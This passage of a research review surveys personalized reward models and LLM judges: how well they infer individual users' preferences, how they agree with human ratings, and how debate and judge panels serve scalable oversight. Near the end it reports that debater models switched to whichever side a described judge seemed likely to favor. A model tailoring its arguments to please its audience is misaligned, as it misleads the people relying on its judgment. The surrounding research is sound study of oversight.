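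Adapting to new users did not help either. For 60 people who were not in the training data, the shared reward was 66.6% accurate. Fitting δ to five of a person's choices lowered accuracy to 65.4%, and fitting it to 50 gave 66.1%.

To test whether the method was too weak to detect differences between users, the researchers also added an artificial difference to the PRISM data. They divided the users into two groups and altered the vectors to give the groups opposite tastes. With 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore detect a strong, simple difference between users from this amount of data, but it could miss weaker or more complicated ones.

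Other studies, including Chen, Zheng and Zhu's analysis of PRISM, have found small gains from personalization. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026), a personalized model predicted people's choices between images with 66.3% accuracy, compared with 64.3% for a general model. The personalized model was also better at predicting average opinion, so the two-point gain may not come entirely from capturing individual taste.

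Kirk and colleagues trained one model on everybody's PRISM ratings and another that also learned a separate vector for each participant. When participants returned two years after giving those ratings, they talked to both trained models, as well as the original Llama model and a version of it prompted with information about them, without knowing which was which. They preferred both trained models to the other two, but the personal vectors gave only a marginal gain over pooled training. Kirk and colleagues point out that pooled training can pick up some differences between people, because different people ask different questions.

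### What could explain the conflicting results

One explanation is that people's choices are noisy and most users have made few of them. This would explain why fitting δ to five choices made results worse, but not why people with over 250 comparisons showed no gain.

The models also differ in whether they let a user's preferences vary by question. Reward basis decomposition gives Ben the same weights for every question. If he wants two sentences about necklaces but a full explanation of a medical test, the two preferences may cancel out, and the model will infer no preference about length. P-GenRM can write a different rubric for each question. The planted preference doesn't show which approach is better, because it was the same for every question, and a linear model can represent that kind of preference.

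P-GenRM may also benefit from past choices that are closely related to the current one. Its history consists of the user's choices in earlier turns, and on PRISM several of these can come from one conversation. A user who has just rejected two evasive answers about religion will probably reject a third, but those rejections may be little help in predicting what the same person wants from a recipe.

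Finally, the comparisons differ. PersonalRewardBench keeps only requests on which reasonable people might disagree, while reward basis decomposition used PRISM without this filter, so personal taste should matter more in PersonalRewardBench. Running both methods on the same comparisons, once with each user's own history, once with a stranger's and once with none, would show which of these explanations matters most.

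High accuracy can also be an artifact of how the data is formatted. LoRE, one of the personalized methods that Rezk and colleagues tested, scored about 98% accuracy on PRISM with its published code. According to *Reward Basis Decomposition*, the code stored each chosen answer as plain text and each rejected one as a list with brackets and quotation marks, so the model could identify the chosen answer by its punctuation. With both answers in the same format, accuracy fell to about 59%.

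### Learning from writing samples

Some methods avoid the shortage of votes by using texts that people have written. In *PersRM-R1*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that reads one sample of a person's writing and two new texts, reasons about the style of each, and scores how well each new text matches the sample. They created about 17,200 training pairs from articles, emails and essays by 63 authors. In most of these pairs, the model had to distinguish the author's style from that of another writer or a language model.

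The 7-billion-parameter version was 93.8% accurate on news articles by new authors and 92.3% on kinds of writing it had not seen in training. Scalar reward models scored below 70%. An ordinary Llama-3.1-70B scored about 94% on both, so a large model can do this without special training.

These figures are much higher than P-GenRM's because the task is to recognize who wrote a text, not to judge what that person wants to read. Ben, for example, may write long emails but want short answers. Some of the matching texts in the training data were copies of the author's own writing with up to six words replaced by synonyms. If the test pairs include such copies, they are easy to recognize. The test covered only five new authors.

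*Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a person's writing but produces a rubric. Its method, PARL, first writes simple criteria that a text either meets or fails. It then checks each criterion against the person's earlier texts and, at the strictest setting, keeps only the criteria that all of those texts meet. A new text's score is the share of the remaining criteria it meets.

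This check removes criteria that fit only one text, but it would keep "uses correct grammar", which distinguishes Ben from almost no one. PARL therefore adds a reinforcement learning stage that rewards rubrics for scoring the person's real text higher than imitations by other models. SynthesizeMe and P-GenRM have no comparable test of whether a criterion distinguishes one person from another. But PARL's rubrics describe how a person writes, so they have the same limitation as PersRM-R1 when the person wants an assistant to write differently than they do.

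### Learning from response times

A vote shows which answer Ben prefers but not how strongly. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) study whether a model can learn a new person's reward from a few choices in its prompt, without retraining. They model the strength of a preference as the sum of the differences between two answers' features, each multiplied by the weight the person gives that feature. For a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind language models, they prove that choices alone can leave an error for some new users, no matter how many the model sees.

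In the proof, the model summarizes a user's choices by averaging z × φ, where z is +1 or −1 depending on which answer the user picked. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the expected value of z is tanh(φ·θ / 2), which flattens out for strong preferences, so the summary is a nonlinear function of θ. The simplified transformer can only apply a fixed linear formula to this summary, and no such formula can recover θ for every possible user.

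Sun and colleagues' proof applies to a simplified transformer, which fails because its formula is linear. It doesn't support their broader conclusion that adaptation from choices alone is fundamentally impossible. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the pairs are varied enough, ordinary logistic regression can recover θ from many choices. The proof is still relevant in practice because real users make few choices and a model has to adapt quickly.

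Their remedy is to record how long each choice takes, since people usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. In a standard psychological model of decisions, the average of z divided by the average response time t equals 2φ·θ, so the flattening cancels out. In simulations with GPT-2, adding response times raised accuracy on people unlike those in training from 69% to 88%. In an experiment where 42 people chose between foods, accuracy rose from 63% to 71% with 16 past choices.

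Response times may be less useful for judging text. Someone who takes a minute to choose between the necklace answers may have spent most of that time reading 356 words. He et al. found that clicks and reading times often made a judge's predictions worse. The theory also averages response times over many people with identical tastes, which is impossible for one user who makes each choice once.

### Plausible rubrics that are wrong about the person

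The main danger of inferring a user's criteria is producing a rubric that sounds right but doesn't describe that user. Suppose a model infers Ben's criteria from three of his past choices, and considers 20 features, such as tone or the use of examples, that have no influence on him. By chance, about five of them will point in the same direction in all three choices. Brevity does influence Ben, but if he picks the shorter answer 73% of the time, he will do so in all three choices only 39% of the time. The model can then write a fluent persona based on one of the five accidental patterns.

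Ryan and colleagues compared personas with PRISM participants' own descriptions of what they wanted from a language model, which SynthesizeMe had not been given. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each persona was a strong match for a description. Personas written by Llama-3.3-70B were judged a strong match for the right person's description 56% of the time and for a randomly chosen person's 46% to 47% of the time. The personas therefore contain some personal information, but much of their content would fit a stranger almost as well. GPT-4o-mini's errors may partly explain why the gap is small.

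Two sample analyses of one PRISM user in *P-GenRM* show how this can happen. The user had apparently once preferred a reply that offered to recommend music and asked about genre. The explanation in the analysis for a music question is that the user likes clarifying questions, while the explanation in the analysis for a question about moral responsibility is that the user likes concise answers. Either explanation could be right. According to the second analysis, the user also gives "values" a weight of 30 on ethical topics, but its weight in the rubric that follows is 5.

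Both rubrics put helpfulness first, factual accuracy second, and fluency third. Most people would accept such a rubric, so it is hard to notice that it contains little about the user. Ma and colleagues noted that personal rubrics overlap with what people generally want. A model can therefore use a generic rubric to pick many of the answers a user prefers, while attributing its verdicts to the user's personality.

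A rubric can also become outdated. *Personalized Memory Rubrics* (2026) tests learned criteria for what an assistant should remember about each user. Personal rubrics helped some groups but lowered performance by 4.4 percentage points for frequent users whose preferences changed quickly. The researchers suggest that these preferences changed before the system had collected enough reliable evidence of them.

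Users can at least object to written criteria. If P-GenRM inferred that Ben values practical detail above brevity, he could correct it in a few words. People may welcome that chance, since participants in the survey by Kirk and colleagues were more favorable toward systems that ask for their preferences than toward those that infer them from chat history, demographics or psychological profiles.

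## Tests of judges against human ratings of personalized answers

MyScholarQA answers scientific questions with long, cited reports and lets users correct what a model has inferred about them. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) tested it first with simulated users and a model judge, and then with real researchers who could comment on the results.

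### A research assistant with simulated and real users

The tool uses papers that a researcher selects to infer a profile of 25 statements about what the researcher knows, believes and prefers. When the researcher asks a question, the tool proposes actions, such as adding a section on metrics. Some of these actions draw on the profile and others are generic. The tool then writes a report, carrying out the actions the researcher approves.

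Balepur and colleagues simulated users by pairing benchmark questions with papers by computer scientists who had not asked those questions. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified 97% of the profile statements as consistent with the papers they cited. It rated personalized actions as better suited to the profile than generic ones in 91% to 95% of comparisons. One of the researchers checked samples of its verdicts and agreed with 82% to 97% of them, depending on the measure.

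In a small early trial, five real users liked personalized and generic actions about equally often, which gave a reason to doubt that users would share the judge's strong preference for personalized actions. The judge had only assessed which actions matched a written profile, while the users were deciding what would help with their question.

In the main trial, 21 computer science researchers each brought five papers and three questions to a 90-minute interview. They judged profile statements, proposed actions and how the reports carried out those actions, and were satisfied in 73% of 1,044 judgments. Balepur and colleagues sorted the complaints and found nine common errors. The last column shows each error's share of the complaints about that type of output.

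| Output | What users objected to | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Terms or details that don't fit the user's field | 27.6% |
| Profile | A general claim that is true of only some of the papers | 17.9% |
| Profile | A convention of the whole field presented as a personal trait | 12.8% |
| Profile | A false contrast, such as "You are X, not Y" | 12.2% |
| Action | Too narrow | 43.8% |
| Action | Strays from the question | 23.6% |
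| Report | Too vague | 38.0% |
| Report | Wrong style or format | 25.3% |
| Report | Ignores part of the requested action | 22.8% |

The automatic metrics had missed all nine, partly because they measured something else. The accuracy metric, for example, checked whether the cited papers contradicted a statement, so a statement could pass and still exaggerate how far it applied to the researcher. Some less common complaints depended on things only the user could know. In 8.3% of complaints about profiles, for example, the statement was true but the user did not care about its subject.

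### Predicting which outputs users liked

Balepur and colleagues then tested whether a judge could have caught these errors if told what to look for. They built a test set for each of the nine errors. For every output that a user disliked because of that error, they added two outputs that the same user liked, one chosen at random and one similar in style to the disliked output. Users therefore liked two thirds of the outputs in each set.

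A majority-class baseline always gives the most common answer, regardless of the output. Here that answer is "satisfied", which is correct 66.7% of the time. A judge's accuracy is evidence of skill only if it is higher than this.

Four LLM judges received the same context as the users, along with a definition of the error being judged and six worked examples. None of them beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin on any of the nine errors. Giving them fewer examples or leaving out the definition did not help. The definition specified which quality to consider, but not what a particular user required. Some participants wanted code in their reports, while others wanted formulas or tables, and it may not have been possible to infer these preferences from their papers.

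The judges may still have had useful information despite this result. Suppose a set contains 30 disliked outputs and 60 liked ones, and a judge flags 21 of the disliked outputs and 24 of the liked ones. It is right in 57 of 90 cases, or 63%, which is below the baseline. But the user disliked 47% of the flagged outputs, compared with 33% of the whole set, so the flags would help someone decide which outputs to check.

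The test could also have missed a modest advantage over the baseline. The published percentages imply that each set had about 54 to 129 outputs, and the correction for multiple comparisons made the test strict. On the smallest sets, a judge would have needed more than 80% accuracy to pass.

Balepur and colleagues studied one tool, built on 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4, and all their participants were computer scientists. Other users might complain about different things. They acknowledge that a judge with a better prompt, or a reward model trained on more data from real users, might do better than the four judges they tested.

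Few studies test LLM judges against human ratings of personalized answers. Balepur and colleagues reviewed 31 papers on personalization from ACL 2025, a major conference on language technology. More than half used LLM judges, but only ten checked whether the judge was reliable, and only two ran studies with real users.

### Extracting traits from conversations

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (June 2026) divides personalization into three stages: extracting traits from a user's past conversations, choosing the traits that matter for a new question, and writing an answer that uses them. It compares models with people at each stage. Three paid annotators supplied the human judgments.

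The annotators checked 1,983 of the traits that Llama-3.3-70B extracted, covering 47 real users of a public chatbot and 30 invented users from other benchmarks. They judged an additional 22% of the traits from real conversations to be doubtful or wrong, compared with those from invented ones. Benchmarks with invented users therefore probably make trait extraction look easier than it is.

More than half of the doubtful or wrong traits were overgeneralizations. For example, the model inferred from one translation request that the user was learning French. Another 16% came from mistaking details of a task for facts about the user, as when the model concluded from a fictional cover letter that the user had five years of marketing experience.

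Many of these mistakes were easy to fix. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model often used for classification, on the annotators' verdicts. It then flagged doubtful traits for the extracting model to revise. In a sample of 250 traits, the revisions raised the share that people accepted from 58% to over 90%.

### Choosing too many traits

Next, the researchers paired the real users' traits with 41 questions from another dataset. The annotators and five models decided whether each of about 4,000 traits should affect the answer to the question it was paired with. The models were Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma-4-31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

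Each annotator marked about 20% of the traits as relevant, while the models marked 40% to 60%. The average kappa was 0.60 between two models, 0.43 between two annotators and 0.30 between a model and an annotator, so the models' agreement with each other was a poor guide to their agreement with people.

The low agreement between models and people results mostly from this over-selection. Suppose a person marks 20% of traits and a judge marks 50%, including every one that the person marked. They agree on 70% of traits, and chance would give 50%, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. This is the highest kappa that a judge marking half the traits can reach with that person.

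The table compares some of the models with the annotators' majority vote. Precision is the share of the traits the model marked that the majority also marked. Recall is the share of the traits the majority marked that the model also marked. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
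| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on human labels | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

The wording of the task may explain part of the gap. The instructions were to mark a trait as relevant if it would change the answer in any way, including its tone or examples. For a question about the difference between a mode and a scale in music, Qwen3-4B, before training, marked the user's creativity as relevant because a creative person might appreciate different examples, which is a fair reading of the instructions. People seem to have applied a stricter standard and asked whether the trait should change the answer. However, refining the prompt helped only slightly.

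Also, according to a caption in the appendix, the annotation form displayed the models' votes for reference. If the annotators saw these votes, their own judgments probably shifted toward them, so the true disagreement may be larger.

Similar problems occur when models write answers. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) describes over-personalization as remembering the right fact but using it too often, too explicitly or in the wrong context. *OP-Bench* (2026) used attention weights to measure how strongly different parts of the prompt influenced the models it tested. Stored facts about the user received more weight than the user's question, even when the facts were irrelevant.

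Training on human labels fixed much of the over-selection. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching the annotators' majority. Its F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.64, higher than that of any of the five larger models. After training, the model rejected the creativity trait on the music question because the question only asked for a basic definition.

Training improved the model but made it miss about a third of the traits that people considered relevant, up from 6%. The model also learned the majority view of three annotators, which may be wrong for a particular user.

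### Overrating personalized answers

In the final stage, each of the five models wrote answers using only the traits that the annotators had marked as relevant. The annotators and the same five models then compared these answers with generic ones on a scale from 1 (strong preference for the generic answer) to 5 (strong preference for the personalized one), with 3 meaning no preference.

People rated 54.6% of the personalized answers equal to or worse than the generic ones, but they slightly preferred the personalized answers overall, with an average rating of 3.18. All five judges gave higher ratings than people did.

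| Judge | Average rating | Rank correlation with the average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |

Llama overrated personalized answers the most, but its ratings correlated most closely with people's. The researchers describe proprietary judges as closer to people than open-weight ones, but Llama is an exception.

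The correlations are low partly because the annotators disagreed with each other. The average correlation between two annotators was about 0.33. If raters correlate with each other at r, one more rater should correlate with the average of three others at roughly

3r / √(3 + 6r)

With r = 0.33, this gives 0.44, so the best judges, at 0.36 to 0.38, were probably only somewhat worse than a fourth annotator would have been. But by a similar calculation, a judge whose ratings matched the average opinion of a large group could reach about 0.77, so the judges could have done much better.

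Training helped much less here than it did with relevance. Several small reward models trained on the annotators' ratings reached a correlation of only about 0.3. The study had about 1,100 ratings, covering just 80 comparisons, so it is unclear whether a larger dataset would have produced a better judge.

Other studies report much higher agreement. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine graduate students and an LLM judge compared pairs of answers for a user with a given profile. The judge agreed with the students' majority in 90% of cases (kappa 0.80). The answers came from two small models before and after further training, so many pairs may have differed clearly in quality. In *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), ratings by people and by Claude Sonnet 4 were significantly correlated when both used the same rubric.

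These results suggest that a model can often judge how well an answer fits a stated profile or rubric the way other readers do. But the students were not the users, and outside readers can be wrong about a user, as the crowd workers' guesses about survey answers showed. The annotators in *Re-Centering Humans* were not the users either, and the users had not asked the questions, which came from a different dataset. The low correlations in that paper therefore don't show how well a judge would predict the users' own ratings.

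### Rewarding answers that mention the user

Judges may overrate personalized answers partly because they rely on visible signs of personalization. An answer might begin "Given your interest in machine learning..." but otherwise be generic. The researchers had GPT-5.4 identify answers that explicitly mentioned a trait, and compared each judge's average ratings for answers with and without such mentions.

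People gave nearly the same ratings to answers with and without explicit mentions of the user's details, with a difference of 0.03 points. GPT-5.4 was close to people, rating answers with mentions 0.07 points lower, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated them 0.39 points lower. Several open-weight judges rated them higher. If Ben's profile says that he is a nurse, some open-weight judges would probably favor an answer about necklaces that opens by mentioning his job, and Claude would tend to favor one that doesn't, but neither preference shows whether Ben likes such openings.

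Models that mentioned traits more often in their own answers also tended to reward such mentions more as judges, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Claude mentioned traits in only 5% of its answers, the lowest rate of the five models. A judge may therefore be rewarding a familiar way of writing, which would resemble the self-preference that Mikhailov and colleagues measured.

The evidence for this link is weak because it comes from only five models. A rank correlation of 0.90 means that the two rankings differed only in the order of two neighboring models. Two unrelated rankings of five models would agree at least this closely by chance about 4% of the time, and would have a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 8% of the time.

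Judges sometimes err in favor of less personalization. *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 403 imaginary conversation histories written by models. Each history came with one answer that used it correctly and one with a planted error. Judges had to say whether an answer used the history correctly, too little or too much. On a sample of 100 histories, two people caught 94.4% of the answers that used the history too little, while the best judge with published scores, Kimi K2.5, caught 63.9%. People caught 56.3% of the answers that used the history too much and Kimi caught 70.0%, but Kimi also wrongly flagged 26% of the correct answers, compared with 5.5% for people.

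Across the benchmark, judges classified 26.6% of the answers that used too little of the history as using too much. Highlighting the relevant parts of the conversation helped only slightly, so the main difficulty was deciding how much those parts should influence the answer. Judges picked the correct answer 89% of the time when they compared the two answers side by side, but when they scored the answers separately, the correct one scored higher in only 63% of pairs. The benchmark's designers, not real users, decided which answers were correct.

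### Users who judged their own answers

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people judged answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, which provided the first-person labels that *Re-Centering Humans* lacks. For each question, a model wrote one answer using facts about the person and one without them. The researchers chose pairs in which these facts made a substantial difference.

When the model was instructed to use the facts where relevant, people preferred the personalized answer 38.7% of the time and the other answer 41.9%; the rest were ties. When it was instructed to use them whenever possible, those figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

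The researchers tested judges on the 291 pairs for which people had a strong preference. GPT-5.2 saw the question, the personal facts and both answers, and predicted the person's choice 58.1% of the time. Always choosing the answer without personal facts would have been right 55.0% of the time. With so few pairs, the difference could easily be due to chance. When GPT-5.2 judged each pair in both orders, it picked the personalized answer in 67.2% of pairs, while the users themselves picked it in 45.0%. The use of outside annotators therefore does not fully explain the overrating in *Re-Centering Humans*.

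Giving GPT-5.2 a list of criteria raised its accuracy only slightly, to 59.6%. The researchers then fitted a simple model that learned from people's choices how to weight 12 features, including the relevance of the facts and the length of the answer. It reached 72.8% on people outside its training data. The judge could apply the criteria but could not weight them by how much each one mattered to users.

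Some of this gain may come from recognizing which model wrote the answers. People usually preferred the personalized answer when Claude Opus 5 wrote both answers, and the other answer when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote both. Based on the published figures, a rule that used only which model wrote the answers would be right 64% of the time. The fitted model also beat this rule, so it had learned more than how to recognize the writer.

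The researchers compare the judge's accuracy with people's consistency. Ten participants judged some of their pairs again three days later and kept 73.9% of their strong preferences. A judge's accuracy can exceed that figure. For example, if each choice independently matches a person's settled preference 85% of the time, two choices agree 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time, but a judge that always picked the settled preference would match 85% of individual choices.

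The fitted model gives each feature the same weight for every user, and its two largest weights favor answers that have more headings and are longer.

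## What this means for scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully check themselves, often with the help of other models. One simple form is an LLM judge that marks another model's answers. Another is debate, proposed by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues in 2018, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less than either picks the winner. The hope is that false claims are harder to defend than to refute, so even a weak judge will usually pick the true answer.

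Researchers test such methods by choosing questions they can already answer, hiding the answers from the judge, and counting how often the judge is right. This only works if a correct answer exists and somebody can check it later. A programmer can check code by running it, and an expert can check a claim about a study by looking the study up. For the necklace question, the only check is to ask Ana or Ben. A stronger judge may be much more accurate than they are about gold and silver, but Ben is still the authority on whether he wanted two sentences.

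### Is it true, and does it suit this person?

A judge evaluating an answer to a personal question has to assess both whether the answer is true, which is the same for everyone, and whether it suits the person who asked. Most judges combine the two in a single score, so a developer can't tell whether a low score reflects an error or the answer's length.

More capable judges should get better at checking whether an answer is factually right, and oversight research is mostly about helping weaker judges do this. Judging which answer suits a particular user is different because the user already has the information the judge lacks. But a user's choice is poor evidence about the facts. If Ben picks a short answer that says gold never scratches, his vote shows that he liked the answer, but he might have voted differently had he known it was wrong.

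### What happens when a system selects hard for the wrong taste

A mildly biased judge can do real harm when a system uses it to choose among many answers. The following calculation illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose answers vary in quality, Q, and style, S, where a higher S means a longer answer. Q and S are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution. Ana values an answer at Q + S, and Ben values it at Q − S. The judge scores it at Q + m × S, so m measures how strongly the judge favors long answers. The system writes 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

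1. The scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + m²). The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages 1.77 × √(1 + m²).
2. An answer with score x has an expected quality of x / (1 + m²) and an expected style of m × x / (1 + m²). The winner's average quality is therefore 1.77 / √(1 + m²), and its average style is m times that.
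3. Compared with an answer picked at random, Ana gains 1.77 × (1 + m) / √(1 + m²) and Ben gains 1.77 × (1 − m) / √(1 + m²).

| Weight on style, m | Gain in quality | Ana's gain | Ben's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 2.37 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.98 | 2.45 | −0.49 |

At m = 0.5, Ben still benefits, but only a third as much as Ana. At m = 1.5, he would be better off with a random answer, even though the judge selects answers of above-average quality. The judge would still agree with him on 44% of random pairs, which looks only slightly worse than guessing.

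Selecting the best of 100 answers instead of 16 increases Ben's loss at m = 1.5 from 0.49 to 0.70, and it also increases Ana's gain. Reinforcement learning can push a model further toward high scores than best-of-16 does, so it could also increase both. The table assumes that length and quality are independent, which isn't true of real answers, so it shows only the direction of the effect.

### Whether several judges are better than one

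Taking a majority vote of several judges is a common remedy for an unreliable judge, but it doesn't help when they all make the same mistakes. If nine judges are each right 60% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 73% of the time. But if the nine have no information about the user and all pick the short necklace answer because 60% of users prefer it, they are wrong for the same users, and their vote is still right for only 60%.

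Judges share many errors on ordinary questions too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item came with labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, n judges carry about as much information as

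n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.39, nine judges are worth 2.2. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas a simulation with independent errors predicted about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority readings, since the answer counted as correct was the one most people chose. This can't explain the whole result, because even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Weighting the judges by their accuracy hardly helped, and asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

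Newer and more accurate judges share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for judges. Each was right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Choosing judges from different companies didn't make their errors more independent. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the judges were individually right 71% of the time on average, while their combined vote was right 68% of the time.

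Weaker judges added independent information to the panel. The errors of frontier models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07, and a mixed panel of 11 judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent ones. But the weaker judges also made more mistakes, so the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time on RewardBench, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone.

Hossain and colleagues also show how shared errors can mislead a developer comparing two systems. When ten judges with shared errors vote on 100 pairs, their 1,000 votes provide less evidence than 1,000 independent votes would. On one part of RewardBench, treating every vote as independent produced a statistically significant winner in 28% of simulated comparisons where a test that counted each pair once did not.

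In these studies, the correct answer was the same for everyone. A closer test of taste is *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark about where to place an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. The researchers took 258 conversations and inserted the same advertisement before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. People compared two placements at a time on six questions, such as which read more naturally and which they preferred overall, and could call a tie. In half of the comparisons, the advertisement was labeled "sponsored".

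Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted these choices:

| Judge | With label | Without label |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Majority of eight models | 47.9% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-8B trained on human choices | 50.5% | 55.8% |

Guessing among the three options would be right a third of the time. Taking a majority vote of the judges made almost no difference, partly because nearly all of them shared a preference, which a vote can't correct. People preferred the advertisement after the answer when it had a label and late in the answer when it didn't, but seven of the eight judges preferred it after the answer in both cases.

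Even a perfect judge might not be able to reach 100%. The 18,576 human judgments work out to one per question for each comparison, so a judge has to predict one person's choice with no information about that person. Nobody knows how much of that choice is predictable. The small trained model's results show that judges could have done better, but it learned how people in general react to advertisements. Part of its gain came from ties. Without the label, it recognized 53% of the cases where a person saw no difference, compared with 3% for GPT-5.4.

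Giving every judge Ben's profile would remove one cause of shared errors, but the judges might still draw the same wrong conclusion from it. Their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right about him, because the models in *Re-Centering Humans* agreed with each other much more than with people.

### Debates about facts

Debate gives a judge arguments to consider instead of more votes. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. Participants first judged whether claims about the disease, such as one about how well cloth masks work, were true. They then questioned either two copies of GPT-4o that argued for opposite answers or a single copy that argued for a randomly assigned answer, a setup called consultancy. The correct answers came from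 scientific papers.

Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while with consultancy it went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Rahman and colleagues then replaced the human judges with GPT-4o. Without any personal information, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after a debate. When both GPT-4o and the debaters had a participant's demographics and beliefs about COVID-19, its accuracy was 78.5%.

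After debates, personas did not make GPT-4o judge more like the people it was imitating. It agreed with them 67.9% of the time without a persona and 66.1% with one. A judge that imitated these people perfectly would have the same accuracy as them, 70.1%. Two judges with accuracies of 78.5% and 70.1% would agree on about 61% of true-or-false claims even if their mistakes were unrelated, so most of the agreement could come from both being right. The personas seem to have helped GPT-4o assess evidence, which is useful for oversight, but not predict what a particular person would decide, although in consultancy they raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

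Debate does not help every judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues used 100 questions about little-known technologies, each with one true and one false statement. Judges chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers balanced the human judges so that about half started with a false belief about the general topic.

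People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement. The published percentages fit a group of 92 people, which gives the final figure a margin of error of about ten points, so 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Model judges with no assigned beliefs started with much higher accuracy and had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (a change that could be due to chance), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

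Voting helped people in this experiment. When small groups voted after reading a debate, their accuracy was 62.5%, up from 43.1% before the debate. Increasing a panel of models from three to seven made no significant difference. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% for panels of seven judges drawn from five models and given different personas. It did not help panels made up of copies of one model.

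*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies debate as a way to label answers for training. A strong model solves a problem, an equally strong critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The problems came from programming contests and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, so the researchers could check every verdict.

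The judge did better in three of five pairings of a strong and a weak model when it read a critic's arguments as well as those of the model that wrote the solution. The critic didn't help in the other two. The three gains were 14 to 16 points on a measure that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally, although one shrank to seven points with a simpler prompt. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first message, so a single critique worked about as well as a full debate.

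Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings, but it suggests why debate may not help with taste. A critic can point to an input that makes a program fail, and the judge can work through it. If a critic objects that Ben will find the long necklace answer tiresome, it usually has no more information about Ben than the judge has, and the judge can't check the objection. A critic that could quote Ben's past choices would be more useful, but none of these experiments tried this. All three used questions with factual answers, and Elasky and colleagues say they have not tested whether their result extends to questions that are harder to verify.

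### Debates without a correct answer

An earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), did use subjective questions. It started with 300, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time. The study asked four models for their own view several times, in different words, and kept the 145 questions on which every model was consistent. The models then debated each other, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

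Before some debates, a model was told that the judge was the kind of person who would disagree with its own view, and it could choose which side to defend. All four models often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to favor, but they rarely switched when they had no description of the judge. Two ways of using a model as a judge favored opposite kinds of argument. In the debates, models were more persuasive when they defended their own view, but when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant.

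The judge, Haiku, was told to be objective rather than play the person described to the debaters, so the experiment can't show whether switching sides would have persuaded that person. It does show that the outcome depended heavily on the judge. Haiku picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time across debates with different debaters and arguments. One side may have been easier to defend, but Carro and colleagues think Haiku's own views played a large part. When the debaters took turns, Haiku also tended to favor whoever spoke second, which resembles position bias.

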